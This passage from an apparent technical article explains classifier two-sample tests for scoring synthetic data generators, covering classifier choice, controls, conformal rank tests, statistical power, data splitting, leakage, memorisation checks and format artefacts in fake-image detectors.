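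But rounding fixes the decimals without weakening the classifier, and logistic regression can rank generators misleadingly. On the Adult table, it ranks CTGAN above the TabSyn copy, although XGBoost identifies CTGAN's rows as fake almost every time. A logistic-regression score is reasonable evidence that column averages match but poor evidence of realism, and the more closely generators match single columns, the less it can distinguish between them.

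Generators can do well against a strong classifier. In the comparison by Achterberg and colleagues, the lowest AUC any method reached on each of eleven tables ranged from 0.511 on a table of medical visits to 0.923 on News, with a median of 0.77. The method they propose, which achieved the 0.511, is itself built from XGBoost models. A detector of the same family might have trouble with the patterns the generator failed to learn, so such a result would be more convincing if a different kind of classifier confirmed it.

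### Changes of mean and changes of spread

XGBoost is a safe first choice for tabular data, but the strengths of other classifiers depend on how the real and generated data differ. In *c2st*, a poster from Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf, Schmerler and Steinbach report more than 5,000 runs on artificial data. They drew 5,000 points from one ten-dimensional normal distribution and 2,500 from another, and controlled the difference exactly by varying either the mean or the spread of the second distribution.

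Changes in spread were harder to detect. The random forest and XGBoost detected them well. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the majority label of the training points closest to it, failed even with more data. Neural networks failed in some settings with 1,000 points and many dimensions, but succeeded with more data.

The distances between points explain why the nearest-neighbour classifier fails. In a ten-dimensional example, a tight cloud of points has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and a wide cloud has a standard deviation of 2. Two points from the tight cloud are typically about 4.5 apart, two from the wide cloud about 8.9, and one from each about 7.1. Points from the wide cloud therefore usually lie closer to the tight cloud than to each other, so the classifier gives nearly every point the tight cloud's label and scores not far above chance. The best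 possible accuracy here is 0.93, which the other classifiers converged to.

This weakness matters because generators often produce data with too little spread. A generator that produces mostly typical patients and few unusual ones can match every average in the table. It could easily pass the test if the classifier is a nearest-neighbour model or a logistic regression.

Training matters as much as the choice of classifier. Bischoff and colleagues' under-trained network scored 0.50 when 0.65 was possible. An evaluator who relied on that score would estimate a total variation distance of 0, when the true value was 0.30.

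### Several classifiers, tuning and controls

Schmerler and Steinbach advise comparing at least two classifiers. The strongest is the one to report, because the highest true accuracy gives the tightest lower bound on TV, and averaging in a weaker classifier's result loosens it. Computing time is rarely an obstacle for tabular data, as XGBoost can process ten million points in about a minute on one GPU.

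Picking the highest of several scores increases the risk of a false alarm. If the hospital tried five classifiers on a perfect generator, each with a 5% chance of rejecting it by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23% if their errors were independent. To avoid this, the hospital can choose the classifier and its settings on a validation set and score only that classifier on the held-out records. Alternatively, it can test all five at a 1% level, which raises the threshold for rejection from 217 correct verdicts out of 400 to 224. Its original classifier, with 228, would still exceed that threshold.

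Evaluators can use controls to check whether any of their classifiers is good enough, which trying more classifiers does not show. In a control, they run the whole procedure on data where they already know the answer.

A *negative control* compares two samples of the same real data. The hospital could draw 2,000 records from its archive, split them at random into two groups of 1,000, label one group "generated" and proceed as in the real test. The records can include ones the generator trained on, since the control doesn't involve the generator. Over many repetitions, the accuracy should scatter around 0.5, and about 5% of the tests should reject. More rejections than that would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as a split that leaks information between training and held-out records. Schmerler and Steinbach ran a similar check with two samples of unequal size from one distribution, to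 show why unequal sample sizes call for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

A *positive control* plants a small difference and checks that the classifier finds it. The difference should resemble the faults the evaluator is worried about. The hospital could add half a standard deviation to the blood pressures in one group. For a normally distributed column, the best possible accuracy is then at least 0.60, so a classifier that scores 0.55 misses at least half of the possible gain over chance. The hospital could also shuffle one column, such as sex, among the records of one group. Shuffling breaks that column's links to the other columns but leaves every column's distribution unchanged, so a logistic regression will fail this control however many records it gets.

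Bansal and colleagues varied the generator's bias in their experiments, including one on gravitational lensing, the distortion of a distant galaxy's image by the mass in front of it. The generator in that experiment reconstructs source images of 16 by 16 pixels, and they mixed an exact version of it with a biased version in adjustable proportions. The ordinary real-versus-fake test rejected the generator in 2% of 50 runs with no bias, 14% at half the full bias, 28% at 0.6, 76% at 0.7 and 100% at 0.8. A pass from this test would be good evidence against a bias of 0.8, but a generator with half the full bias would pass about six times out of seven.

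Reporting such a curve next to a chance-level score would show readers which planted faults the test could have detected, but not whether it could have detected other kinds of fault.

### Conformal C2ST: using ranks instead of verdicts

An evaluator can also extract more from a mediocre classifier. Accuracy can drop to chance merely because the threshold is in the wrong place, so Bansal and colleagues discard the threshold and use only the order of the scores. Their Conformal C2ST, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, works as follows:

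1. Train a classifier on the training records and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Take one held-out generated record and a set of held-out real ones, say nine, and compute for each the classifier's estimate that it is real.
3. Work out where the generated record ranks. If one of the nine real records scores lower, its rank lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and a random number fixes the exact value. The random number also settles ties.
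4. Repeat for every held-out generated record, with a fresh set of real records each time.
5. Test whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The authors use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of ranks below each value and the value itself.

If the generator is perfect, the generated record is another draw from the distribution that produced the nine real ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the classifier's ranking. This holds whatever the classifier has learned, even if it has learned nothing useful, so the false-alarm rate is exact at any sample size. The ordinary test also controls false alarms when the classifier is poor, so the practical gain is mainly in power.

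If the generator is imperfect and the classifier has learned something, generated records tend to rank low. The average rank of the generated records approaches 1 − AUC as the number of real records per set grows. In the earlier example of two normal distributions half a standard deviation apart, the best AUC is 0.638, so the average rank is 0.362, compared with 0.5 for a perfect generator.

Bansal and colleagues use that example to degrade the classifier in controlled ways. They first move the boundary from its best position, 0.25, to 2.25. This adds the same constant to every score, so the ranks stay the same and the conformal test is unaffected, but the accuracy falls from 0.599 to 0.514. On 200 real and 200 generated records, the classifier now labels about 206 correctly. Because it labels almost everything real, that number hardly varies and almost never reaches the 217 needed to reject.

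Rotating the boundary does more harm, because it mixes the uninformative second measurement into the score. At 60 degrees the AUC drops to 0.57 and the accuracy to 0.55. With 200 records of each kind, a simple one-sided rank test would detect the difference about 78% of the time and the accuracy test about 63%. At 90 degrees the score depends only on the uninformative measurement, and the conformal test rejects 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

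Drawing fresh real records for every generated one is practical when a simulator supplies them, but the hospital has only 1,000 reference records. A second version, meant for such cases, ranks all the generated records against one shared set of real ones and tests whether their average rank is below 0.5. This amounts to testing whether the AUC exceeds 0.5, which is close to what Friedman proposed with the Mann–Whitney test. The second version's guarantee on false alarms is only approximate and improves with sample size.

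On the lensing problem, the authors degraded a trained classifier by blending its parameters with random ones, and recorded how often each test detected the fully biased generator:

| Share of random parameters | Ordinary test | One shared set | Fresh sets of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 74% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 6% | 16% | 2% |

The rank tests still work well when the classifier is moderately damaged, but they too fail when the damage is greater. With an undamaged classifier, they were also better than the ordinary test at detecting small faults. At 0.6 of the full bias, the ordinary test rejected in 28% of runs, the shared-set rank test in 50% and the fresh-set rank test in 66%. The authors prove that if the estimated density ratio has a typical error of ε, the average rank moves by at most a constant times ε^(2/3), provided the sets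 of real records are large and the true ratios are not nearly all tied.

This repair can still fail on the quadrant example. A logistic regression trained on those points ends up with tiny weights that reflect only chance. If the weights happen to be equal, the score is proportional to x + y. The sums then range from −2 to 2 for real points but only from −1 to 1 for generated points, so the generated ranks bunch in the middle, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect that. Their average is still 0.5, so the shared-set version, the only one the hospital can readily run on large sets, detects nothing. If chance puts nearly all the weight on one column, both versions fail.

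If the classifier's scores do not reflect a difference between the real and generated data at all, no processing of those scores can recover it. The test also does not show where the data differ or whether the difference matters. The hospital would probably gain more by replacing a logistic regression with a tuned XGBoost than by ranking the logistic regression's scores, and it can do both.

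## How the score depends on the amount of data

A pass also assumes that there are enough records both to train the classifier and to test it. With too little training data, even a tuned XGBoost can miss differences between real and generated records. A small held-out set makes the measured accuracy depend more on luck. Either shortage makes it easier for a bad generator to pass.

### Held-out records and noise

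If the real and generated records come from the same distribution, the classifier labels each held-out record correctly with probability 0.5. For n held-out records, the measured accuracy is approximately normal, with mean 0.5 and standard error 0.5/√n. The standard error is 0.025 for the hospital's 400 records, 0.016 for 1,000 and 0.005 for 10,000. A test at the 5% level rejects the generator when the accuracy is more than 1.645 standard errors above 0.5, so the thresholds for these three sample sizes are 0.541, 0.526 and 0.508.

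A generator with a fault passes if luck keeps the measured accuracy below the threshold. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.5 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the probability of detection as

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. With a true accuracy of 0.52 and 1,000 held-out records, ε√n is 0.632 and z/2 is 0.822. The difference, divided by 0.4996, is −0.38, and Φ(−0.38) is 0.35. The test therefore fails to detect a difference between this generator's records and real ones about two times in three.

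| True accuracy | Power, 400 held-out | Power, 1,000 held-out | Power, 10,000 held-out | Held-out records for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 11% | 16% | 64% | 15,500 |
| 0.52 | 20% | 35% | 99% | 3,900 |
| 0.55 | 64% | 94% | 100% | 620 |
| 0.60 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 150 |

Halving a classifier's excess accuracy over chance quadruples the number of records needed to detect it. The hospital set aside only 1,000 real records, so it cannot reliably detect an accuracy of 0.51 this way. It would need about 7,750 real records in the held-out set alone.

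### Training records and what the classifier can find

The power formula takes the classifier's true accuracy as given, but that accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, use a formula for one case where the dependence is known. The two classes are normal distributions with the same known covariance and different means, and the classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant. This classifier averages the training records of each class, draws the line between the two averages, and assigns a new record to whichever average it lies closer to along that line. With n training records per class, d columns, and means Δ standard deviations apart,

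expected accuracy ≈ Φ( (Δ/2) / √(1 + 2d/(nΔ²)) )

The term 2d/(nΔ²) is the ratio of noise to signal. Each estimated class average has a small error in every column, and these errors add up to a squared length of about 2d/n, while the true difference between the averages has a squared length of Δ². When the noise is larger than the signal, the line between the estimated averages points mostly in a random direction.

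For a shift of half a standard deviation, the best possible accuracy is 0.599. If the records have 100 columns and there are 100 training records per class, the noise term is 8. The square root in the formula is therefore 3, and the classifier performs as if the means were only a third as far apart.

| Training records per class | Expected accuracy | Distance it suggests (2 × accuracy − 1) |
|---|---|---|
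| 100 | 0.533 | 0.07 |
| 800 | 0.570 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.595 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.599 | 0.20 |

The generator is the same in every row, but the smallest sample makes it look three times closer to the real data than it is. On average, this error always favours the generator. A larger held-out set does not remove it, because ten thousand held-out records would only measure the same 0.533 more precisely.

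Too little data also lowers the classifier's accuracy, and a less accurate classifier needs more held-out records to detect the shift. For 80% power, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.595 needs about 170 held-out records, and one with an accuracy of 0.533 needs about 1,400.

The formula depends on the number of training records per column, so 100 records per class with 10 columns give the same accuracy, 0.574, as 1,000 records per class with 100 columns. The formula does not necessarily hold for other classifiers. If the whole shift lies in one column, a decision tree may find it with fewer records than the linear discriminant, which has to estimate all 100 averages. A neural network that starts from raw pixels will usually need far more records.

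Large differences require much less data. In Schmerler and Steinbach's experiment where one ten-dimensional cloud is twice as wide as the other, the scores of all classifiers except nearest neighbours had settled by about 1,000 points per sample. XGBoost's score hardly changed beyond 100,000 points. Evaluators can plot accuracy against sample size for their own data by training on increasing fractions of it. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the classifier has not finished learning, and the final score is too favourable to the generator.

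Training also adds random variation. Lu and colleagues split the variance of a measured accuracy into the held-out noise and the variance among classifiers from different training runs. When they compared road tests from different weeks, the accuracy was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points over repeated training runs. Their held-out sets typically had about 20,000 driving scenarios, for which the held-out noise is at most 0.35 points, so most of the spread probably came from training.

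### Dividing a fixed number of records

The hospital has to divide its 1,000 real records between training and scoring. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off that depends on the classifier. A simple classifier needs few training records, which leaves more for scoring, but it misses complicated patterns.

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021), the extended journal version of the 2016 paper, proves that for linear classifiers and small differences in the mean, splitting the data evenly between training and testing gives the most power. When training data are scarce, the accuracy's excess over chance grows with the square root of the training size. The noise shrinks with the square root of the held-out size. Power therefore depends on the product of the two sizes, which for a fixed total is greatest when they are equal.

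The hospital's 80/20 split is worse than an even split for detecting a difference between real and fake records. If its records had 100 columns and the half-standard-deviation shift, the linear discriminant would reach an accuracy of 0.570 after training on 800 records per class, and the test on 400 held-out records would have a power of about 88%. Training on 500 records per class would lower the accuracy to 0.562 but raise the power to about 99%, because the test would use 1,000 held-out records.

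So the split that detects the fault more often also gives the generator a slightly better score. Holding out more records is better for deciding whether the generated data differ from the real data, while training on more is better for estimating the size of the difference.

Holding records out can simplify the null distribution of a test. *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (Kim and Ramdas, 2020) uses one half of the data to choose a direction and projects the other half onto it, which leaves a single number per record. The test statistic then follows a normal distribution under the null hypothesis, however many columns there are. The binomial calculation for a held-out accuracy is simple for the same reason. The paper's mean and covariance tests lose a factor of √2 in efficiency, so they need about 1.4 times as many records.

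Cross-validation wastes much less data because it uses every record for both training and scoring. But with five folds, any two classifiers share three quarters of their training data, so their predictions are not independent and the binomial distribution no longer gives the correct p-value.

### Does testing by accuracy waste data?

Learning to classify records is harder than deciding whether two samples differ. Ramdas and colleagues quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem as an intermediate step, and they expected that a test based on classification might perform much worse because it ignores this advice.

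Hotelling's test, the classical test for a difference in means, measures the distance between two sample averages relative to the spread of the data. Its power depends on the number of records, the number of columns and the size of the shift in the same way as the power of the classifier accuracy test. The accuracy test can succeed when the number of records grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of columns, because it only needs a classifier slightly better than guessing. Learning an accurate classifier takes a number of records proportional to the number of columns.

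Kim and colleagues calculate that the accuracy test needs more records than Hotelling's test by a constant factor of at least √π, or about 1.77. This factor is smaller for distributions with heavier tails than the normal.

Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, extend the favourable result beyond shifts in the mean. They prove that for several broad families of distributions, including smooth densities and tables of categories, some accuracy test needs nearly the smallest possible number of records in the worst case, up to constant factors. They had suspected that reducing each record to a yes-or-no verdict would discard too much information. For categories, the classifier can simply compare frequencies in the first half of the data.

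Their proof also suggests that the usual practice of training the classifier for accuracy is not ideal for a test. Such a classifier tends to divide the records into large groups, whose counts fluctuate a lot. A classifier that singles out a small group can be better, because small counts fluctuate less.

For the generator that never produces the 2% of patients on dialysis, the best accuracy is 0.51, which takes 15,500 held-out records to distinguish from chance by the binomial threshold. Far fewer are enough if the classifier has learned to single out dialysis patients and the evaluator counts them among the real and the generated held-out records. If the two distributions were the same, five such patients would all be real with probability 1 in 32. About 340 records of each kind give an 80% chance of finding at least five among the real ones. The difficulty is that the classifier has to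 learn to single out the right group without being told which one it is.

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, take a much less favourable view of accuracy tests. They focus on neuroscience, where samples are small and researchers often conclude that a brain region responds to a stimulus if a classifier trained on brain activity beats chance. They simulated 40 observations with 23 measurements each, shifted the mean of one class, and found that tests designed for differences in means detected the shift more often than accuracy tests did.

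The same result held on real brain scans. About 200 people had each listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. A test on means found 1,232 small regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound. A test on the cross-validated accuracy of a linear classifier found 441, of which 399 were among the 1,232.

One cause they give is that accuracy takes only a few values in a small sample. With 40 records, 26 correct verdicts have a p-value of 0.040 and 25 have a p-value of 0.077, so a nominal 5% test has an actual level of 4%. However, when they broke ties at random to bring the level up to 5%, power improved only slightly, so coarseness explains little of the gap. Two other causes they list seem more important. Holding out data is inefficient, and the competing tests were designed specifically to detect a shift in the mean.

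A generator's faults are rarely simple shifts in the column averages. A test on those averages misses any fault that leaves them unchanged, and so does a logistic regression. Rosenblatt and colleagues answer that a test on means can also be run after transforming the data, in any space where a classifier could work. That is true, but someone has to choose the transformation, whereas a classifier can learn one.

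Kim and colleagues suggest using a specialised test when the possible difference is easy to specify, and a flexible classifier when the difference is hard to specify and the data are plentiful or highly structured.

### Shuffling the labels

When the binomial calculation does not apply, as with cross-validation, an evaluator can use Friedman's permutation test, but must retrain and rescore the classifier after each shuffle of the labels.

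For example, suppose the evaluator scores a random forest on its own training records, and it gets 100% of them right. If the evaluator shuffles the labels but keeps the same forest, its predictions match about half of the new labels, so the original 100% looks like overwhelming evidence that the real and fake records differ. But if the evaluator retrains the forest on each shuffled set, it memorises those labels too and scores 100% every time. The original score is then unremarkable, and the test correctly finds no evidence of a difference.

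The same example shows why Rosenblatt and colleagues call training-set accuracy useless for data with many columns. The accuracy is at or near 1 whether or not the labels mean anything, so a permutation test has almost no power, even when the classifier is retrained for each permutation. When the records far outnumber the columns, memorising is harder, and they found that training-set accuracy works well enough and avoids the extra computation of cross-validation.

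With a single fixed split, retraining the classifier after each shuffle is optional. Ramdas and colleagues at first preferred retraining because it tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that beats chance, whereas shuffling only the held-out labels tests one particular classifier. Kim and colleagues later showed that both versions keep the false-alarm rate at its stated level. They add that retraining may give slightly more power, because the shuffled accuracies can take more values, but it requires one training run per shuffle. If the evaluator tuned the classifier using the held-out records, the tuning should also be repeated for each shuffle.

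### Unequal class sizes

The hospital's generator can produce any number of records, so the test could use 9,000 generated records with the 1,000 real ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, would still have a chance level of 0.5, but plain accuracy would not.

If the real and generated distributions are the same, a classifier labels the same share f of each as generated. It is then right about f of the generated records and 1 − f of the real ones, so the average of the two accuracies is 0.5 for any f and any class sizes.

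The two classes also need equal total weight when the classifier is trained. With nine generated records for every real one, a classifier trained for plain accuracy labels a record real only if it is more than nine times as likely under the real distribution as under the generated one. Few records meet that condition unless the generator is very bad, so the classifier's balanced accuracy can be near 0.5 even when the distributions differ considerably.

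The number of real records limits how much extra generated records can reduce the noise in the score. The standard error of balanced accuracy is at most ¼√(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) for n₀ real and n₁ generated held-out records. This bound is 0.025 with 200 of each and 0.019 with 200 real and 1,800 generated records. With 200 real records and an unlimited supply of generated ones, it would fall only to 0.018.

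### Significance and size

A p-value is a poor score because it depends on the number of records as well as the size of the difference. On synthetic data, Lu and colleagues found the same p-value, 0.012, for a small, localised difference (accuracy 0.531) and a broad one (accuracy 0.649), because 0.012 was the smallest p-value that the number of shuffles allowed.

With enough data, every imperfect generator fails the test, as Friedman noted. About 1.5 million held-out records would reveal a true accuracy of 0.501 four times out of five, even though that accuracy corresponds to a detectable distance of only 0.002. Nearly every generator passes when there is little data. On 40 held-out records, the test would reject the generator only about a third of the time if the classifier's true accuracy were 0.60. When a developer reports only that the test "found no significant difference", the reason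 may be a small sample rather than a good generator.

Lu and colleagues therefore require a shift to reach a minimum size as well as statistical significance. They ignore it unless the lower confidence limit on the accuracy exceeds 0.51. They justify this threshold by estimating the 95% margin of error for 20,000 held-out scenarios at about 0.005. The standard formula gives 0.007, which is still less than the 0.01 between chance and their threshold.

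### Reporting an interval and comparing generators

An interval shows both the size of the difference and how precisely the data determine it. For the hospital's accuracy of 0.57, the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.62. The generator's output is almost certainly distinguishable from the real data, but the classifier's advantage over guessing could be anywhere from 2 to 12 percentage points.

When a generator passes the test, the informative number is the upper limit on the classifier's true accuracy. If the classifier gets exactly 200 of 400 records right, its true accuracy could still be as high as 0.541, at a one-sided confidence of 95%. If it gets 5,000 of 10,000 right, the limit falls to 0.508. This limit applies only to the classifier that the evaluator trained. Hore and Barber proved that no procedure can give a useful upper limit on the total variation distance (TV) without further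 assumptions.

For a fairer test, an evaluator can set a maximum tolerable accuracy beforehand, say 0.52, and pass the generator only if the upper limit is below it. Too little data then usually makes the generator fail rather than pass. If the classifier's true accuracy is at chance, the generator has an 80% chance of passing with about 3,900 held-out records. With the hospital's 400 records, it has only about a 20% chance, because the classifier would have to score below 0.48.

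Even with intervals, scores from different papers are comparable only if the evaluators used the same amounts of data. In an example with 100 columns, generator A's output is shifted from the real data by half a standard deviation and generator B's by a quarter. If one paper trains the linear discriminant on 100 records per class for A and another trains it on 10,000 per class for B, the expected accuracies are 0.533 for A and 0.543 for B, so A gets the better score even though it is the worse generator.

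Confidence intervals would not reveal the mistake, because they reflect noise in the held-out sample, not what the classifier failed to learn. If generators A and B were both tested with 10,000 training records per class, A would score 0.595 and B 0.543. Anyone comparing generators should use the same training size, held-out size and classifier for each, and report all three with the score.

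## Leakage, copying and unfair reference data

Even a strong classifier with plenty of data produces a worthless score if the evaluator gives it the wrong records. Some mistakes push the score towards chance and hide a bad generator, while others push it away from chance and make a good generator look bad. The first kind is more dangerous, because a developer will usually look for the reason behind a bad score but will publish a good one.

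### Which records serve which purpose

Suppose the hospital's archive holds 11,000 records. The hospital needs them for four purposes and should use each record for only one:

| Real records | Generated records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | train the generator and choose its settings |
| 640 | 640 | train the classifier |
| 160 | 160 | choose the classifier and its settings |
| 200 | 200 | score the chosen classifier, once |

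Kapar and colleagues note that the score also reflects how well the generator generalises beyond its training records, because it never sees the 1,000 reference records. If the hospital trains the generator on the whole table and tests against the same table, the score no longer reflects this.

Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, trained four generators on every row of 14 tables, including the rows they later used to test their classifiers. This was sensible because they were evaluating the classifiers, and a generator that has seen the test rows makes the classifier's task harder. Using the same setup to score a generator gives it an unfair advantage.

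### A generator that replays its training data

Zein and Urvoy's results include a row called Identity, for a hypothetical generator that outputs an exact copy of the test set. XGBoost's AUC against it was between 0.50 and 0.51. They included the row to show what a perfect score looks like, and no generator can copy records it has never seen. But if the evaluator uses the generator's training data as the reference data, a generator that copies those data gets the same perfect score.

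Fresh reference data help, but less than one might expect. A small version of the earlier stored-value generator keeps its 10,000 training records and outputs one at random each time, which is pure *memorisation*. If the records are so detailed that no two patients share one, the total variation distance (TV) between its output and the real data is again 1.

The evaluator generates 1,000 records, adds the 1,000 reference records and trains the classifier on half of each set. Suppose the classifier stores the 500 generated training records, then labels a held-out record as generated if it exactly matches one of them and as real otherwise.

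This classifier is right about every real record. It is right about a generated record only if the generator had already replayed the same stored record in the training half, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500, or 4.9%. Its accuracy is the average of 100% and 4.9%, which is 52.4%. More generated records make a repeat more likely:

| Generated records | Held-out fakes with a match in the training half | Accuracy |
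|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 52.4% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 70% |
| 20,000 | 63% | 82% |
| 50,000 | 92% | 96% |

In the smallest experiment, the test rejects the generator at the 5% level if the classifier gets at least 527 of 1,000 verdicts right. The classifier gets about 524, so the generator passes more often than not. But about 24 held-out records have a match, and all of them came from the generator. If the two distributions were the same, this would happen about once in 17 million trials, so an evaluator who counts the matches will easily catch the generator.

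Lopez-Paz and Oquab mention this effect in a footnote, crediting a discussion with the researcher Arthur Gretton. A large enough generated sample exposes a memorising generator, because the same unusual samples keep recurring. The hospital can easily generate a large sample, and with balanced accuracy it doesn't need more real records to match the size of that sample.

The calculation assumes a classifier that memorizes individual records, and many classifiers do not. In the Identity experiment, which used three-fold cross-validation, about two thirds of the records had an exact copy with the opposite label in the training folds. A classifier that memorized individual records would have misclassified these and scored well below 0.5. XGBoost scored 0.50, so it apparently memorized very little, and it might miss a replaying generator even with 50,000 records.

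If a generator reproduces its whole training set and the evaluator uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell the two apart, each record's nearest neighbour is its copy, which has the other label. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) point out in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* that the accuracy is then 0. For this classifier, an accuracy far below chance is a sign of copying.

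Lopez-Paz and Oquab advise running the test twice, once against the generator's training data and once against unseen data. The two scores should be similar and close to chance. Among generators that achieve this, they recommend the one with the fewest parameters. For the replaying generator, an ordinary classifier would score about 0.50 against the training data. With 50,000 generated records, a classifier that spots repeats would score 0.96 against unseen data. With 1,000 records, it would score only 0.52, and the gap between the two scores would be hard to tell from noise.

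A developer can also make reference data unfair without any copying, by using it to choose between models. Suppose the hospital saves 20 versions of its generator, and the classifier's true accuracy is 0.57 on each. It scores them all on held-out sets of 400 records and keeps the version with the lowest score. If the errors are independent, that score will be about 0.52 on average, low enough to pass. The chosen generator is no better than the others, and its score on a new set of reference records would be about 0.57.

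### Looking for copies directly

An evaluator who has the generator's training data can look for copies without training a classifier. Meehan and colleagues measure the distance from each generated record, and from each fresh real record, to its nearest training record. They then estimate the probability that a random generated record lies farther from the training data than a random fresh real one. This probability is an AUC with distance as the score, and they test it with the Mann–Whitney test, which Friedman suggested for classifier scores.

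A record from a good generator has a probability of one half of lying farther from the training data than a new real record does. A much lower probability means that the generated records are closer to the training data than new real records are. The replaying generator has a probability of 0, because each of its records lies at distance zero. With only 100 generated and 100 new real records, its result is 12 standard deviations below what a good generator would get. The test also catches a generator that adds a little noise to each stored record, which a search for exact matches would miss.

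A generator may copy the training data in one region and produce samples too far from it in another, and these errors can cancel out in the overall score. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into clusters and test each one. For a model of handwritten digits, the result was 8.5 standard deviations toward copying in one cluster and 3.3 in the opposite direction in another.

*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) objects that the clusters may not match the regions where the generator copies, and proposes another algorithm, which provably detects copying given enough data. Both approaches need a distance that meaningfully reflects similarity, which is hard to define for a record that combines an age, a ward and a blood pressure.

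Companies that sell synthetic data use simpler measures based on the same idea. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists the three most common:

- the share of synthetic records that are identical to a training record
- the distance to the closest training record
- the ratio of that distance to the distance of the second-closest

Half of the leading vendors rely only on such measures to show clients that their data protect privacy.

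*The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes the usual pass criterion, which compares the 5th percentiles of the distances. A generator could pass even if 4% of its records were exact copies of training records, provided the rest were far enough from the training data.

A distance of zero is weak evidence of copying, because records with few columns can match by chance. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) compares each synthetic record's distance to the training data with its distance to an equally large set of unseen real data. About half of the synthetic records should be closer to the training data, but all of the replaying generator's records are. The paper warns against deleting exact matches before publication, because a record's absence from a very large synthetic table would reveal that it was in the training data.

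*The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) presents the problem as an open question. If fake images were real ones with tiny changes, no classifier could separate them from real images, just as none can separate two independent real samples. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues do not know how to tell the two situations apart. Meehan and colleagues' test can do so when the evaluator has the images that the generator copied, but for many commercial generators nobody outside the company has them.

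### Related records and reused test data

Leakage between the classifier's training and held-out records has the opposite effect and makes a good generator look bad. Suppose the generator is perfect and the 1,000 reference records come from 500 patients, each admitted twice with almost the same details. If the hospital assigns records to the two sets at random, about 80% of the held-out real records have a twin in the training set, labelled real. A classifier that recognises the twins and calls everything else generated correctly labels about 80% of the held-out real records and all of the generated ones, so its accuracy is about 0.90 even though the generator is perfect.

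Splitting the data by patient fixes this, because both records of a patient then fall on the same side of the split and the classifier gains nothing by recognising patients. The 200 held-out real records still come from only 100 patients, so the binomial calculation overstates the precision of the score. Frames from one video and crops of one photograph cause the same problems.

Tuning the classifier on the held-out records also inflates the score, for the same reason that reporting the best of several classifiers does. Rafi and colleagues did not use the held-out images to train or choose a model, and they reported the accuracy after the last round of training rather than the highest accuracy from any round.

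### Traces of how the data were collected

A classifier uses any difference between the two samples, including those that have nothing to do with the generator. In a table, admission numbers can reveal the label because only the real ones follow a sequence. Timestamps and the way missing values are written can also reveal it. For images, *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists differences in subject matter, size and shape, compression format, preprocessing, collection procedures and number of images per class.

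The best measurements come from research on detectors, which are classifiers meant to recognise generated images in general. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. The real photographs are stored as JPEG files, which discard some detail, and the generated images are stored as lossless PNG files.

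To test whether detectors used this difference, Grommelt and colleagues trained one on the Midjourney part of the benchmark and showed it real photographs of faces from another collection. It classified 80% of them as real when they were PNG files, 95% after light JPEG compression and all of them after heavy compression. Real photographs contain no traces of generation for compression to remove, so the detector must have learned to associate compression with real images.

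They then aligned the two classes by keeping only real photographs with one JPEG quality setting, compressing the generated images once at that setting, and choosing real photographs of about the same size as the generated ones. Compressing all the images would have been simpler, but it would have left a trace because the real photographs would have been compressed twice and the generated images once.

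Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*. They made four versions of each test image, including a JPEG and a WebP version, and scored detectors on all 16 pairings of a real-image version with a fake-image version. For eight of ten detectors trained by other researchers, swapping the formats of the two classes changed the AUC by between 0.06 and 0.36 on average. They also trained their own detector, a linear classifier on the features of a large image model, before and after matching the JPEG settings of its training images.

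| Measurement | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Grommelt and colleagues: ResNet50, mean accuracy across GenImage generators | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Grommelt and colleagues: Swin-T, mean accuracy across GenImage generators | 74.1% | 85.8% |
| Xu and colleagues: AUC on 24 ordinary test sets | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Xu and colleagues: AUC for the worst combination of formats | 0.575 | 0.771 |
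| Xu and colleagues: average change in AUC when the formats swap | 0.182 | 0.089 |

The detectors of Grommelt and colleagues improved even though alignment cut their training data by more than three quarters. The one result that fell matters more for scoring a generator. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points of accuracy on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, and those points had probably come from image size. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary test sets did not reveal the problem, since the AUC was the same before and after. An evaluator who scored a generator on such data would not notice that the classifier was partly detecting file formats.

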